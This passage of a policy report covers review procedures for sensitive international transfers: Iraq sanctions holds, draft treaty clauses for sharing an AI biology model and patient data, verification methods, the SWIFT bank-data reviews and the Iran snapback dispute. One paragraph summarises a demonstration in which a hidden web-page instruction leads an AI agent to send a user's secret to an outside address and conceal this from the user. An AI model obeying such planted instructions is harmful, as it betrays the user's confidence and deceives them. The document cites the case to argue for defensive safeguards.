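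Even so, the total kept rising. The Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2002) counted 2,200 contracts on hold on July 12, 2002, worth almost $5.5 billion, the highest value in the accounts cited here. That week the committee released contracts worth $43 million and placed new holds on contracts worth $190 million. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken about two and a half years even with no new holds.

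### Who placed the holds, and why

American and British officials told the Volcker inquiry that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and Britain about 10%. Germany and Japan also read the contracts closely while they served on the committee, but most members took part mainly by staying silent. Norway, the Netherlands and Syria never placed a hold.

The United States sent every application to the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Reviewers looked mainly for dual-use goods that might help Iraq build banned weapons, but also for companies secretly owned by the Iraqi regime. They had seven days, so some holds only gave them more time to read long documents.

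The US and Britain also had no reliable way to check what happened to the goods after delivery. There were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002, and the staff who monitored civilian deliveries had no training in weapons inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* cites this gap as a reason for many of the holds.

Other governments were suspicious. A Dutch official told the inquiry that Washington used holds to promote regime change. A Portuguese official considered the holds restrictive but not malicious, since only the US and Britain had enough staff to screen the contracts. Both officials could be partly right, but the procedure made it hard to tell because a hold could last for years without a final decision that anyone could challenge.

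### The humanitarian cost

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan repeatedly criticised the holds. IPS's *POLITICS-IRAQ* (1999) reports that he blamed them for delaying humanitarian goods and attributed most of them to the US and Britain. In April 2000, Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, called the number of holds excessive (Sevan 2000, *Briefing by Benon Sevan, Executive Director of the Iraq Programme*). The Volcker inquiry later reported evidence of corruption involving Sevan, but the backlog figures support his complaint.

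New holds in one week of May 2001 covered water pumps, generators, laboratory equipment and diesel locomotives, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The UN argued that such equipment was crucial for storing and distributing the food and medicine that did get through. The US answered that 90% of contracts were approved and that the holds had little effect. That percentage may well be correct, but it is a poor measure of the harm, because a hospital can't use an approved refrigerator if the generator is on hold.

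None of the accounts cited here separates the harm done by holds from that done by the wider sanctions or by Iraq's government, which the US accused of ordering too little medicine. In July 2002, the programme also lacked the money to proceed with approved contracts worth about $2 billion, so lifting every hold would not have delivered all the goods at once.

### What the holds missed

American and British reviewers were looking for weapons technology and largely overlooked bribery. Iraq demanded secret payments from its suppliers, often 10% of a contract's value, and the suppliers recovered the money by raising their prices. In 2001 and 2002 the UN office that ran the programme warned the committee about high prices in at least 70 contracts. Members placed holds on many of these, but Volcker and colleagues found only one held because of its price. They also found that Iraq had demanded kickbacks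 on at least 45 of the 70.

The inquiry estimated that kickbacks across the whole programme totalled $1.58 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Volcker and colleagues point out that such money could have bought smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold.

The UN office shared responsibility with the committee, since under rules introduced during the programme it approved at least 28 of the 70 contracts itself. One US official also said that suspicious prices nearly always came with a dual-use concern, which then became the official reason for the hold. The British government told the inquiry that other members already attacked it for its weapons-related holds, and that it thought holds based on price alone would be politically impossible to sustain. The rules didn't penalize members for placing holds, but the political criticism led Britain to reserve them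 for what worried it most.

The consensus rule also protected the kickbacks, because any one member could block an investigation as well as a contract. Russia saw no credible evidence to justify an investigation, and when the committee could not agree, the default was to do nothing.

The accounts cited here do not show how many of the held goods would have ended up in weapons. The holds may have prevented serious harm, but their number and value do not measure how much.

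### How the Council changed the default

The Council first exempted the safest goods from the committee's review. From March 2000 the UN office could approve food, and soon medicine and other items, from a "green list" without waiting for the members. This shortened the queue but did not speed up contracts for other goods.

In May 2002 the Council replaced this list of safe goods with a list of suspicious ones, the Goods Review List. *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (United Nations, 2002) sets out the new procedure. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA had 10 working days to check a contract against the list, and if they took no action, it passed. Items not on the list no longer needed the committee's approval. A listed item went to the committee, which had another 10 working days, and silence again meant approval. The rest of the contract could go ahead in the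 meantime.

Members could still refuse an item or ask for more information, but a question could no longer block a contract indefinitely. If the supplier did not answer within 90 days, the application became inactive, and after another 90 days it lapsed. Once the supplier answered, the committee had 20 working days to act, and if it did nothing, the item passed.

Under the old rules, too, silence counted as approval of a contract unless someone placed a hold. The Council reversed the default for cases where a member had asked a question and then done nothing. It also required an explanation for each refusal and let the applicant request another decision based on new information.

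In December 2002 the Council added a quantity test for certain medicines and chemicals. The Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* explains that the UN office estimated normal civilian use. The committee reviewed only orders above that amount. This dealt with stockpiling without delaying ordinary hospital orders.

The new procedure took effect on July 15, 2002. The UN's Office of the Iraq Programme returned old contracts containing dual-use items to the governments that had submitted them, which could then apply again. It recirculated the rest under the new deadlines. About a month later, it still listed 2,020 contracts worth about $5.08 billion as "previously placed on hold". One of its officials told the Volcker inquiry that many contracts were eventually released. But the new default was tested for only eight months before war began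 in March 2003, and much of that time was spent on the old backlog.

### The two systems compared

| | Iran procurement channel | 661 Committee before July 2002 | 661 Committee from July 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 20 working days, extendable to 30 | 2 or 7 days | 10 working days for experts, then 10 for the committee if the item is listed |
| Silence at the deadline | Approves at day 30 | Approves | Approves |
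| One member objects | Refusal, unless the Joint Commission agrees by consensus to approve | Contract waits or fails | Item fails, with an explanation |
| One member asks a question | At most 10 extra working days | Contract waits on hold | Supplier has 90 days before the file becomes inactive; committee then has 20 working days |
| Longest wait on the reviewers | About 50 working days | No limit | Fixed at each stage |
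| Known result | 24 approvals and 3 rejections by June 2018 | Almost $5.5 billion on hold at the peak | Too short a record to judge |

The channel's deadlines look better, but the channel handled 37 requests in two and a half years, while the Iraq programme dealt with about 36,000 contracts. Nobody knows whether seven governments could have kept to a 30-day limit with that many files. They might have let most of the files pass unread, as most members of the 661 Committee did.

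### The same transfer under three defaults

Suppose the laboratory in A and the health agency in B submit a complete file for the weights on day 0. Each State has 20 working days to respond. If a State asks a question, the agency has 30 working days to answer, and the State then has 10 working days to decide. A third system has the same first deadline but, like the old Iraq rules, lets a question hold up the transfer indefinitely. State B approves promptly in every case, so the outcome depends on State A.

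| What happens | Silence approves | Silence blocks | Silence approves, but a hold has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves on day 15 | Delivery on day 15 | Delivery on day 15 | Delivery on day 15 |
| A never responds | Delivery on day 20 | Refusal on day 20 | Delivery on day 20 |
| A asks a question on day 18, the agency answers on day 30, and A does nothing more | Delivery on day 40 | Refusal on day 40 | Still waiting on day 1,000 |
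| A asks a question on day 18 and the agency never answers | Application lapses on day 48 | Application lapses on day 48 | Still waiting on day 1,000 |

The open-ended hold is the worst of the three for both sides. The weights can be transferred if A's official is on leave for the first 20 days, but if the official sends even one question in that time, A can block the transfer forever without giving a reason.

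Silence should count as a refusal for transfers of the weights and the clinical dataset. A mistaken refusal makes patients wait some weeks, but nobody can recall a file that went abroad because a message was unread. Silence can count as approval for remote access, because the sender can switch it off.

### The clause for A and B

If silence blocks a transfer, a State can stay silent to avoid giving the reasons it owes. A second deadline for a named minister makes this harder, since a minister cannot easily claim to have missed the message. If the minister also says nothing, the weights should still stay where they are, but the other State should be free to withhold its own deliveries. The silent State then has a reason to answer for as long as it wants those deliveries.

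The holds that Clause 1 allows after a delivery also need an end date. A State should be able to renew a hold once, because a real leak may take more than a month to investigate. The other side should not be able to outlast a hold by ignoring questions.

> **Clause 4. Deadlines, silence and holds** (1) The clock starts when both States' offices have a complete file. An office that reports no gap within 5 working days accepts the file as complete. (2) Each State then has 20 working days to approve, block or ask questions. (3) If a State misses a deadline for a delivery that the sender cannot take back, such as weights or patient data, the delivery may not go ahead. A named minister of that State then has 10 working days to approve it or block it under Clause 3. If the minister does not answer, the other State may withhold its own deliveries until it receives a decision. (4) For remote access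 that the sender can switch off, silence at the deadline counts as approval. (5) A question stops the clock for at most 30 working days, and the application lapses if the applicant does not answer in that time. If the applicant answers, the State has 10 working days to decide and may ask one further round of questions, only about the answer. (6) A hold under Clause 1 ends after 20 working days unless the State renews it once, in writing, for another 20, or blocks the transfer under Clause 3. These periods do not run while the other side has questions to answer. (7) After a block, the applicant may apply again with new information, and each State then has 10 working days to decide. (8) Only named reviewers may read a file, and nobody may use it for commercial purposes. Each office records every approval, block and missed deadline and shares the record with the other.

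## Joint review and the evidence it needs

Under Clause 4, the deadlines start when both States' offices have a complete file, but A and B still have to agree on what goes into the file. In a joint review, representatives of both States use this shared evidence to examine a transfer. Some of the evidence is as sensitive as the weights or the patient records.

### What reviewers have to establish

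Reviewers need to know what the biology model can do. The usual evidence comes from evaluations, in which specialists try to get the model to help with a dangerous task. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: making sure the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective. A successful attempt proves that the model can help with the task, but a failed one may only mean that the testers lacked time or skill. The laboratory in A also has little reason to test its own model hard, because it wants the dataset.

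For the clinical dataset, testers can try to match the anonymized records to real people. Even if they fail, patients may be identified later, because a genetic sequence never changes and a relative could post a matching one on a genealogy site.

Reviewers also need to know who will use the model. Cloud companies face the same question about customers who rent large amounts of computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes identity checks that cover a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. But a customer can lie about its purpose, and if one provider turns it away, it can split its work among several others. In B's case, the most important evidence is the published law that gives the army institute access. Even an honest list of staff would not reassure A unless B exempted the model from that law.

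An outside auditor can assess whether the agency can keep the weights secure by inspecting its computers and hiring people to try to break in. But the audit covers the system only as it was on the day of the visit, and a careless administrator can undo the protections a week later. The audit also mainly tests defenses against intruders, while B's government can get a copy of the weights by ordering the agency to hand one over.

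The hardest thing to establish is whether A could check the declared use after delivery. The agency can keep logs, but it could leave things out of them. Software can classify computing jobs by signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy at spotting AI training. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on people trying to evade detection. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, and 200 of the agency's 10,000 jobs secretly train a new model. It flags 190 of those and 490 of the other 9,800, so 72% of its alarms are false. It also can't distinguish a civilian patient from a soldier.

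People who work at the agency could tell A's inspectors what they know. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim. But an army doctor who spoke to the inspectors might go to prison, so B would first have to protect such people by law.

### When the evidence gives away the secret

Each of these checks exposes something sensitive. If B's testers may ask the model two million questions before deciding whether they want it, they can train a copy on the answers and cancel the deal. A learns how to break into the agency's computers by auditing them. And a tester has to identify a patient to prove that the records are identifiable.

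*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives an example from drug discovery in which a prospective partner wants to check an AI's claim about a molecule. If the partner sees the molecule's structure, it already has the secret that the owner hoped to sell.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would solve this, because it is a mathematical procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It suits statements that can be written as an exact calculation, such as "the delivered file is the one we tested", but not "this model is safe to give to a hospital". *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* also cites limits on how quickly anyone can check a calculation that relies on answers from an outside source, and these limits apply even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

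### Testing without a handover

The simplest remedy is to test on the owner's premises. B's experts travel to the laboratory, question the model and leave without files. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. The visitors still learn from the model's answers, and the laboratory learns from their questions what B is worried about. The laboratory could also show them a different model from the one it later sends, so the visitors can record the file's digital fingerprint and compare it with that of the delivered file.

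An agreed test set limits what the visitors can ask, but if the laboratory sees the questions early, it can train the model to pass. Each State could instead write its own questions in secret and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would later show whether anyone had changed it. The questions can still leak. A good set of questions about pathogens is a partial guide to making a pathogen, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers can reveal national security information to a partner.

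A trusted third party could see everything and report only its conclusions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests a vetted or jointly trusted panel for the most sensitive assessments. The panel would protect its methods but release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. But it would hold both sides' secrets in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies. A and B would also have to find people they both trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order," and staffing them would add to the difficulty.

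Confidential computing replaces some of that trust with hardware. The laboratory's model and B's test questions go into a sealed part of a chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved. Neither side can read what the other puts in, and the chip reports which model it ran. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and the output can reveal secrets even if the seal holds.

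An AI agent inside the sealed area can also send secrets out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a demonstration with invented data in which a user tells an agent a secret and asks it not to pass it on. The agent then opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address and not to mention doing so. The agent sends the secret, and its reply to the user contains only the opening hours listed on the page. The paper proposes recording every outgoing message before it is sent, so that the user can discover the leak afterwards. That may be enough for a company that wants to establish who was responsible, but it would not prevent a leak of B's patient data. A and B should therefore run their tests on machines with no outside connection.

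The most restrictive remedy is an information barrier, a device or procedure that examines the secret and releases only a yes or no. For example, it could report whether the biology model scores above the agreed level without showing any of its answers. A programme that the US Department of Homeland Security wants to extend to EU countries works similarly. According to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, the department would search a partner's border records but receive fingerprints or other biometric data only if there was a match.

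A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a series of them can identify one person. Suppose B's dataset covers a million patients, and A knows that one of them is a minister with a rare disease. If A may ask any yes-or-no question, it can ask whether the minister's record is in the first half of the file, then whether it is in the first half of the remaining records, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 answers are enough to find the record. The States therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

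The parties also have to trust the checking tool. Bucknall and colleagues note that a rival who helps build such a tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. They suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

### Why better checks can make agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying limits the data it gives inspectors, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI speeds this up because the tools that detect violations can also extract other information from the same data, including data collected years earlier.

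A dispute between A and B could start with a monthly count of the questions the agency asks the model. A's analysts notice that the count jumps during army exercises. B is alarmed that they can see this and switches to reporting yearly totals. A's parliament complains that yearly totals prove nothing and asks for inspectors at the agency, but B's generals call the inspectors spies.

Daley supports the argument with the history of nuclear talks and a hypothetical US–China agreement on large training runs, but doesn't measure how strong the effect is. The effect is probably weaker for A and B, since a hospital's use of one model reveals much less about a country than the inside of its largest data centres does.

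Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the evidence needed to show compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors should test how much information leaks under repeated questions, and a party that wants more access should have to justify it with tested evidence. Daley accepts that this would only slow the cycle, because some leakage is unavoidable and no agreement can stop intelligence services from combining the data with what they know from elsewhere.

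### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues assess joint safety research against four risks. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, such as by planting a hidden flaw. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly records what both sides already know, while an evaluation can uncover something new and dangerous. They base this judgement on reasoning rather than measurement, and they don't conclude that rivals should avoid joint evaluations.

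It suggests that A and B share the testing method but not the dangerous material. They could jointly write the software that runs the tests and agree on how to score the answers, without sharing their pathogen questions.

Rivals have done this kind of work before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues say this helped the two countries make progress on arms control. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much its visitors could see. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test ban treaty. A and B could rehearse their review in a few weeks with a harmless model and invented patient records.

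### Joint testing by government institutes

Government AI institutes have been testing models together since 2024, through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial on a single model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial as a proof of concept.

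The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, with institutes from six other members. They tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. This matters to A and B if their staff speak different languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in one language may comply with it in the other.

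The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Because methods for testing agents were still new, the participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions that the institutes of Singapore and South Korea have also jointly evaluated whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

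No rival states have taken part in these exercises together. The UK AI Security Institute lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom as participants in the third exercise. China and Russia are not members of the network, and even the United States is missing from the lists for the second and third exercises. The closest the US and China have come to joint testing is their stated plan in November 2026 to compare ways of testing models before release.

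The exercises are useful evidence that institutes can agree on a method, and that they need to, because small differences in how they prompt a model or grade its answers can change the result. They provide little evidence about the leakage problem, because the institutes tested models they could already use, mostly on public tasks, and none had to trust another with a secret. A bad result also could not stop a transfer.

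### Checking requests for bank data

The EU and the United States have held joint reviews involving secret information since 2011. Soon after September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began using records of international bank transfers to trace terrorist money through its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The records came from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. When SWIFT stopped keeping European messages on its American server, the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep access to them. The European Parliament rejected the first version and approved a second in July 2010.

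The safeguards have three layers. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for data before SWIFT may answer it. Overseers then watch the searches Treasury analysts run on the data. Every few years, officials from both sides review the whole arrangement.

According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), Europol received 33 requests in the three years to November 2021, each covering about four weeks of data, with an average of 136 pages of documents. It spent about two days on each request and approved them all without asking for more information. The Commission explains that the Treasury had improved its paperwork in response to earlier questions from Europol. That may be true, but the unbroken run of approvals could also mean that the check has become routine. Europol also has an interest in approving requests, since it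 receives almost half of the leads that the searches produce.

The EDPS (2019), the EU's data protection supervisor, also reviewed this check, examining six recent requests on a two-day visit. According to eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement*, the EDPS made eight recommendations and concluded that Europol verified requests well overall.

### Overseers who can stop a search

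Requests bring in data in bulk, mostly about people who aren't suspected of anything. Before searching it, an analyst must enter the reason for linking the target to terrorism. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission can read every search, as it happens or afterwards, and block it. The Treasury doesn't pass on any information until they have finished their review.

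In the same three years the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, mostly as they happened and always within one working day. They queried 697 and blocked 114, or about 1 in 260, for being too broad. This is the most convincing part of the system because the overseers see how the data is actually used, rather than relying on a promise, and can stop one search without stopping the rest of the programme.

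The arrangement works partly because the Treasury's analysts use a single system in a building where the overseers have an office. The health agency in B would run the model in many hospitals, and somebody with a copy of the weights could run it on a computer that no overseer knows about.

### The periodic review and its critics

For the sixth joint review, in March 2022, an EU team of four visited Europol and the Treasury. The team had access to the logs of all searches and picked 20 at random to examine in detail. It found no violations, but the Treasury withheld some information on those searches because investigations were still running.

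Twenty searches is a small sample. If 1 search in 100 broke the rules, a random sample of 20 would contain no violation 82% of the time. The team would have had to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The overseers had already checked every search, so the sample was a second check, but it could only have exposed a widespread failure.

Secrecy limited the review in other ways. Team members signed non-disclosure agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury checked the report for classified information before publication. It also refused to disclose how much data it receives, arguing that detailed figures would show terrorists which message types and regions to avoid. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the volume is reasonable. The report does mention one failure, which the Treasury discovered in September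 2020. It had kept some data beyond the five-year limit, left over from a copying operation that auditors had watched. Analysts could not search that copy, and the Treasury deleted it a week later with auditors present.

The sharpest criticism is about who may read the evidence. In November 2011, Europol's own data protection supervisors audited the checks it uses to protect Europeans' data. A member of the European Parliament asked to see their report, Europol refused, and the member complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies. The Ombudsman was legally entitled to inspect the report and required to keep it confidential. But technical rules for carrying out the agreement gave the US a veto over sharing any information it had supplied. The US used the veto, and in 2014 the Ombudsman had to close the inquiry without seeing the report. Neither the EU's member governments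 in the Council nor its Parliament had approved those technical rules.

### Airline passengers

Under a separate agreement, in force since 2012, airlines send US border officials the booking details of everyone who flies between the EU and the United States. This agreement also has joint reviews, including one mentioned in MLex's *EU Commission adopts terrorist finance tracking programme assessment report*, but no body like Europol checks individual requests, and no European overseer can stop a search. It therefore relies far more on the periodic review, which comes only after officials have used the data. The bank agreement is the better model for A and B, because neither can take back what the other has already learned.

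### When reviewers agree on the evidence

The bank data reviewers checked only whether officials followed the agreement and left any "political judgement" on it to others. The EDPS likewise treated the agreement's validity as outside its role. In a report quoted by Statewatch, Europol's supervisors saw a clear tension between narrowing the requests and running a programme that depends on bulk data, and said that legislators had to strike the balance.

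Technical experts are often under pressure to settle such questions anyway. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

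A and B will have disagreements of the same kind. Suppose the reviewers agree that an attacker could probably identify about 20 of the million patients in the dataset, and that the true number lies between 5 and 50. The laboratory considers this a tiny risk, but B decided beforehand to accept no more than 10. The reviewers should report 20, with the range, and work out how to bring the number down to 10 or fewer, such as by removing the patients with the rarest diseases. They should then leave the decision to B's office rather than split the difference or keep testing until one side gives up.

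Sometimes no condition will resolve a disagreement. If both sides agree that army doctors would use the model to treat soldiers, but A calls that military use and B calls it medicine, further tests won't settle it. The reviewers should say so in writing and refer the question to the two governments.

A reviewer may also present a moral or political objection as a technical doubt, because technical doubts sound more neutral. The other reviewers can ask which result would satisfy that reviewer. If no result would, the objection isn't about the evidence. It helps to set standards before anyone sees the results, because a State that raises its standard afterwards has to do so openly.

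### The clause for A and B

The review file should let each State check the other's claims without receiving the weights or the records early. Each State's own watchdogs should also have access to the file, or what happened to the Ombudsman will happen again. A and B can use the same kind of overseers as the bank agreement to monitor how the items are used after delivery.

> **Clause 5. Evidence and joint review** (1) A complete file contains a test report on the item, with its digital fingerprint; a list of its users and of every law that could give others access; a security audit less than six months old; and a plan for checking its use. (2) Each State names three reviewers. They test the item on its owner's premises, or on a sealed system that both States have approved, with no outside connection. (3) Before testing, the States agree on the methods, the limits and the number of questions.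 Each may keep its own test questions secret if it first gives the other a fingerprint of the list. A State that wants further tests must show what the agreed ones could not detect. (4) The reviewers report the facts they agree on, the range of uncertainty and any facts they dispute. They may propose conditions, but each State decides under Clause 3 whether a risk is acceptable. (5) Each State may place an overseer where the other uses a covered item. The overseer sees who ran each job and why, but not patients' records, and may suspend a single job for one working day while the two offices examine it. (6) Once a year the reviewers examine at least 300 jobs chosen at random and publish how many they checked, queried and found in breach. (7) In addition to the reviewers named under Clause 4, each State's courts, auditors and data protection authority may read the file in confidence. The other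 State may not prevent this, but may withhold test questions that would help someone make a weapon.

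## Settling a dispute over a stop

State A blocks a new version of the biology model because army doctors work in one of the health agency's hospitals. State B replies that those doctors cannot use the model, that treating a wounded soldier is medicine anyway, and that A has no business judging how B runs its hospitals. This reply raises three separate disputes. A technician can check the hospital's computers to see who uses the model, and a lawyer can work out whether treating soldiers counts as "military use" under the agreement, but neither can decide for A whether the way B runs its hospitals should concern it.

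### From technical talks to countermeasures

Agreements often list several ways to settle a dispute, starting with the cheapest. The parties move on to the next one only if they fail to agree.

| Step | Who takes part | Disputes it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical talks | Specialists from both sides | Facts that both can check | Specialists cannot make concessions |
| Standing commission | Officials who meet regularly, in private | Ambiguous events and cases the text did not foresee | It can do nothing unless both sides agree |
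| Ministers | Politicians | Values, and bargains across several issues | They may trade away a sound objection |
| Expert panel | Outside specialists | Facts that the parties still contest | Experts need a clear question |
| Binding arbitration | Outside lawyers or judges | The meaning of the text | The loser may ignore the ruling |
| Countermeasures | The injured party alone | A refusal to comply | They hurt both sides and do not show who was right |

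When one state breaks an agreement, the other can respond with a countermeasure, an act that would normally break the agreement too. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The US prepared to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles, but the two governments agreed on arbitration the day before the ban would have started. The arbitrators decided that Pan Am could switch planes and that the planned ban was not out of proportion.

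If A wrongly blocked the new version of the model, B could respond in kind by withholding patient histories, but it would not be allowed to give its army the weights it already has, because nobody could reverse that.

### The Iran deal's 65 days

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a general procedure for complaints, separate from the deadlines in its procurement channel. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the *JCPOA* (2015) set out the steps:

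1. A participant that believes another is breaking the deal complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. Any participant can then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Either side of the dispute can ask for an Advisory Board alongside the ministers or in place of them. Each side appoints one member, a third is independent, and the board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
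3. The Commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complainant that is still dissatisfied, and considers the breach significant, may stop keeping its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote.

Without extensions, the steps take at most 65 days. But the Commission and the ministers could each extend their period by consensus, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the deal did not limit how often or for how long.

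No one in this procedure rules on who is right. The Commission generally worked by consensus, so the accused state could block any finding against it. The one exception EEAS gives is that five of the eight participants could decide disputes over inspectors' access to suspicious sites. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had the five votes needed. After the United States left in 2018, the other four needed Russia, China or Iran to join them.

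### Snapback, a veto in reverse

An ordinary UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could later have vetoed any attempt to restore them. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* avoid this by having the Council vote, after a complaint, on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes such a resolution within ten days of the complaint, the Council's president must. Unless it passes, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day following the complaint.

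Under this "snapback", Russia could not use its veto to stop sanctions from returning, but the United States, Britain and France could each veto continued sanctions relief. Germany had no veto but could make the complaint. A complainant could call off the process within the 30 days if the issue was resolved.

Using the mechanism was risky because Iran had declared that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Using it over a modest grievance could therefore end the whole agreement.

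The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said the country was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

### How three governments used it

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) complained to the Joint Commission on January 14, 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the first 15-day period became indefinite on February 4. More than five years of intermittent talks followed.

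On August 28, 2025, the three governments notified the Security Council. Their letter, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (E3, 2025), cites inspectors' figures from May showing that Iran had about 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, 28 times the deal's limit, and had enriched some of it to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. The governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran took steps to address their most urgent concerns.

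Russia mainly attacked the procedure. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) argues that the Commission never met to consider the 2020 complaint, so the Europeans had skipped a compulsory stage. It adds that they had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping restrictions beyond October 2023, and so could not use the deal's penalties. A day before the notification, Iran had disputed the European account of the procedure in a letter to the EU, published as *INFCIRC/1311* (2025). China blamed the American withdrawal for Iran's reduced compliance.

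The Europeans have the stronger case on whether the process began. The EU official who coordinated the Commission acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it, and the Commission met the next month to follow it up. It is less clear whether they had exhausted the process. Britain told the Council that the resolution required only a notification, but paragraph 37 of the deal also calls for a description of the complainant's efforts to complete the earlier steps. The dispute procedure does not address the claim that a party in breach cannot complain about another's breach, and no court had the power to rule on it.

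The status of the old complaint mattered because a new one might not have run its course in time. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18, 2025, and the right to use snapback would have expired with it. If the Europeans had started again on August 28 and every step had taken its full time, the process would have ended on November 1, two weeks too late.

On September 19, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without the vetoes. A week later the Council rejected an extension of the sanctions relief by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The old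 sanctions returned at the end of September 27.

### Sanctions without a monitor

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned and that the matter ended on October 18, 2025. On December 2, 2026, Iran objected to the UN Secretary-General reporting on Resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

The return of sanctions was also supposed to revive a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the Council has to appoint the experts by consensus, and it never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) say that Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April 2026. The committee has no chair and cannot work. On September 17,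 11 members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. Their ordinary vetoes disabled much of the monitoring that snapback was meant to restore.

Governments that accept the sanctions can still enforce them. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions that France, Germany, Britain and the United States might take part in a separate monitoring team, like the one formed after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

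The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. Britain's ambassador says Iran has kept inspectors out of its nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). This failure is weak evidence against snapback, because Israel and the United States bombed the sites that month and Iran was at war for much of 2026.

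A and B can avoid the trouble over the panel by choosing its members before a dispute arises. Snapback itself is less useful to them because it cannot retrieve a copy of the weights.

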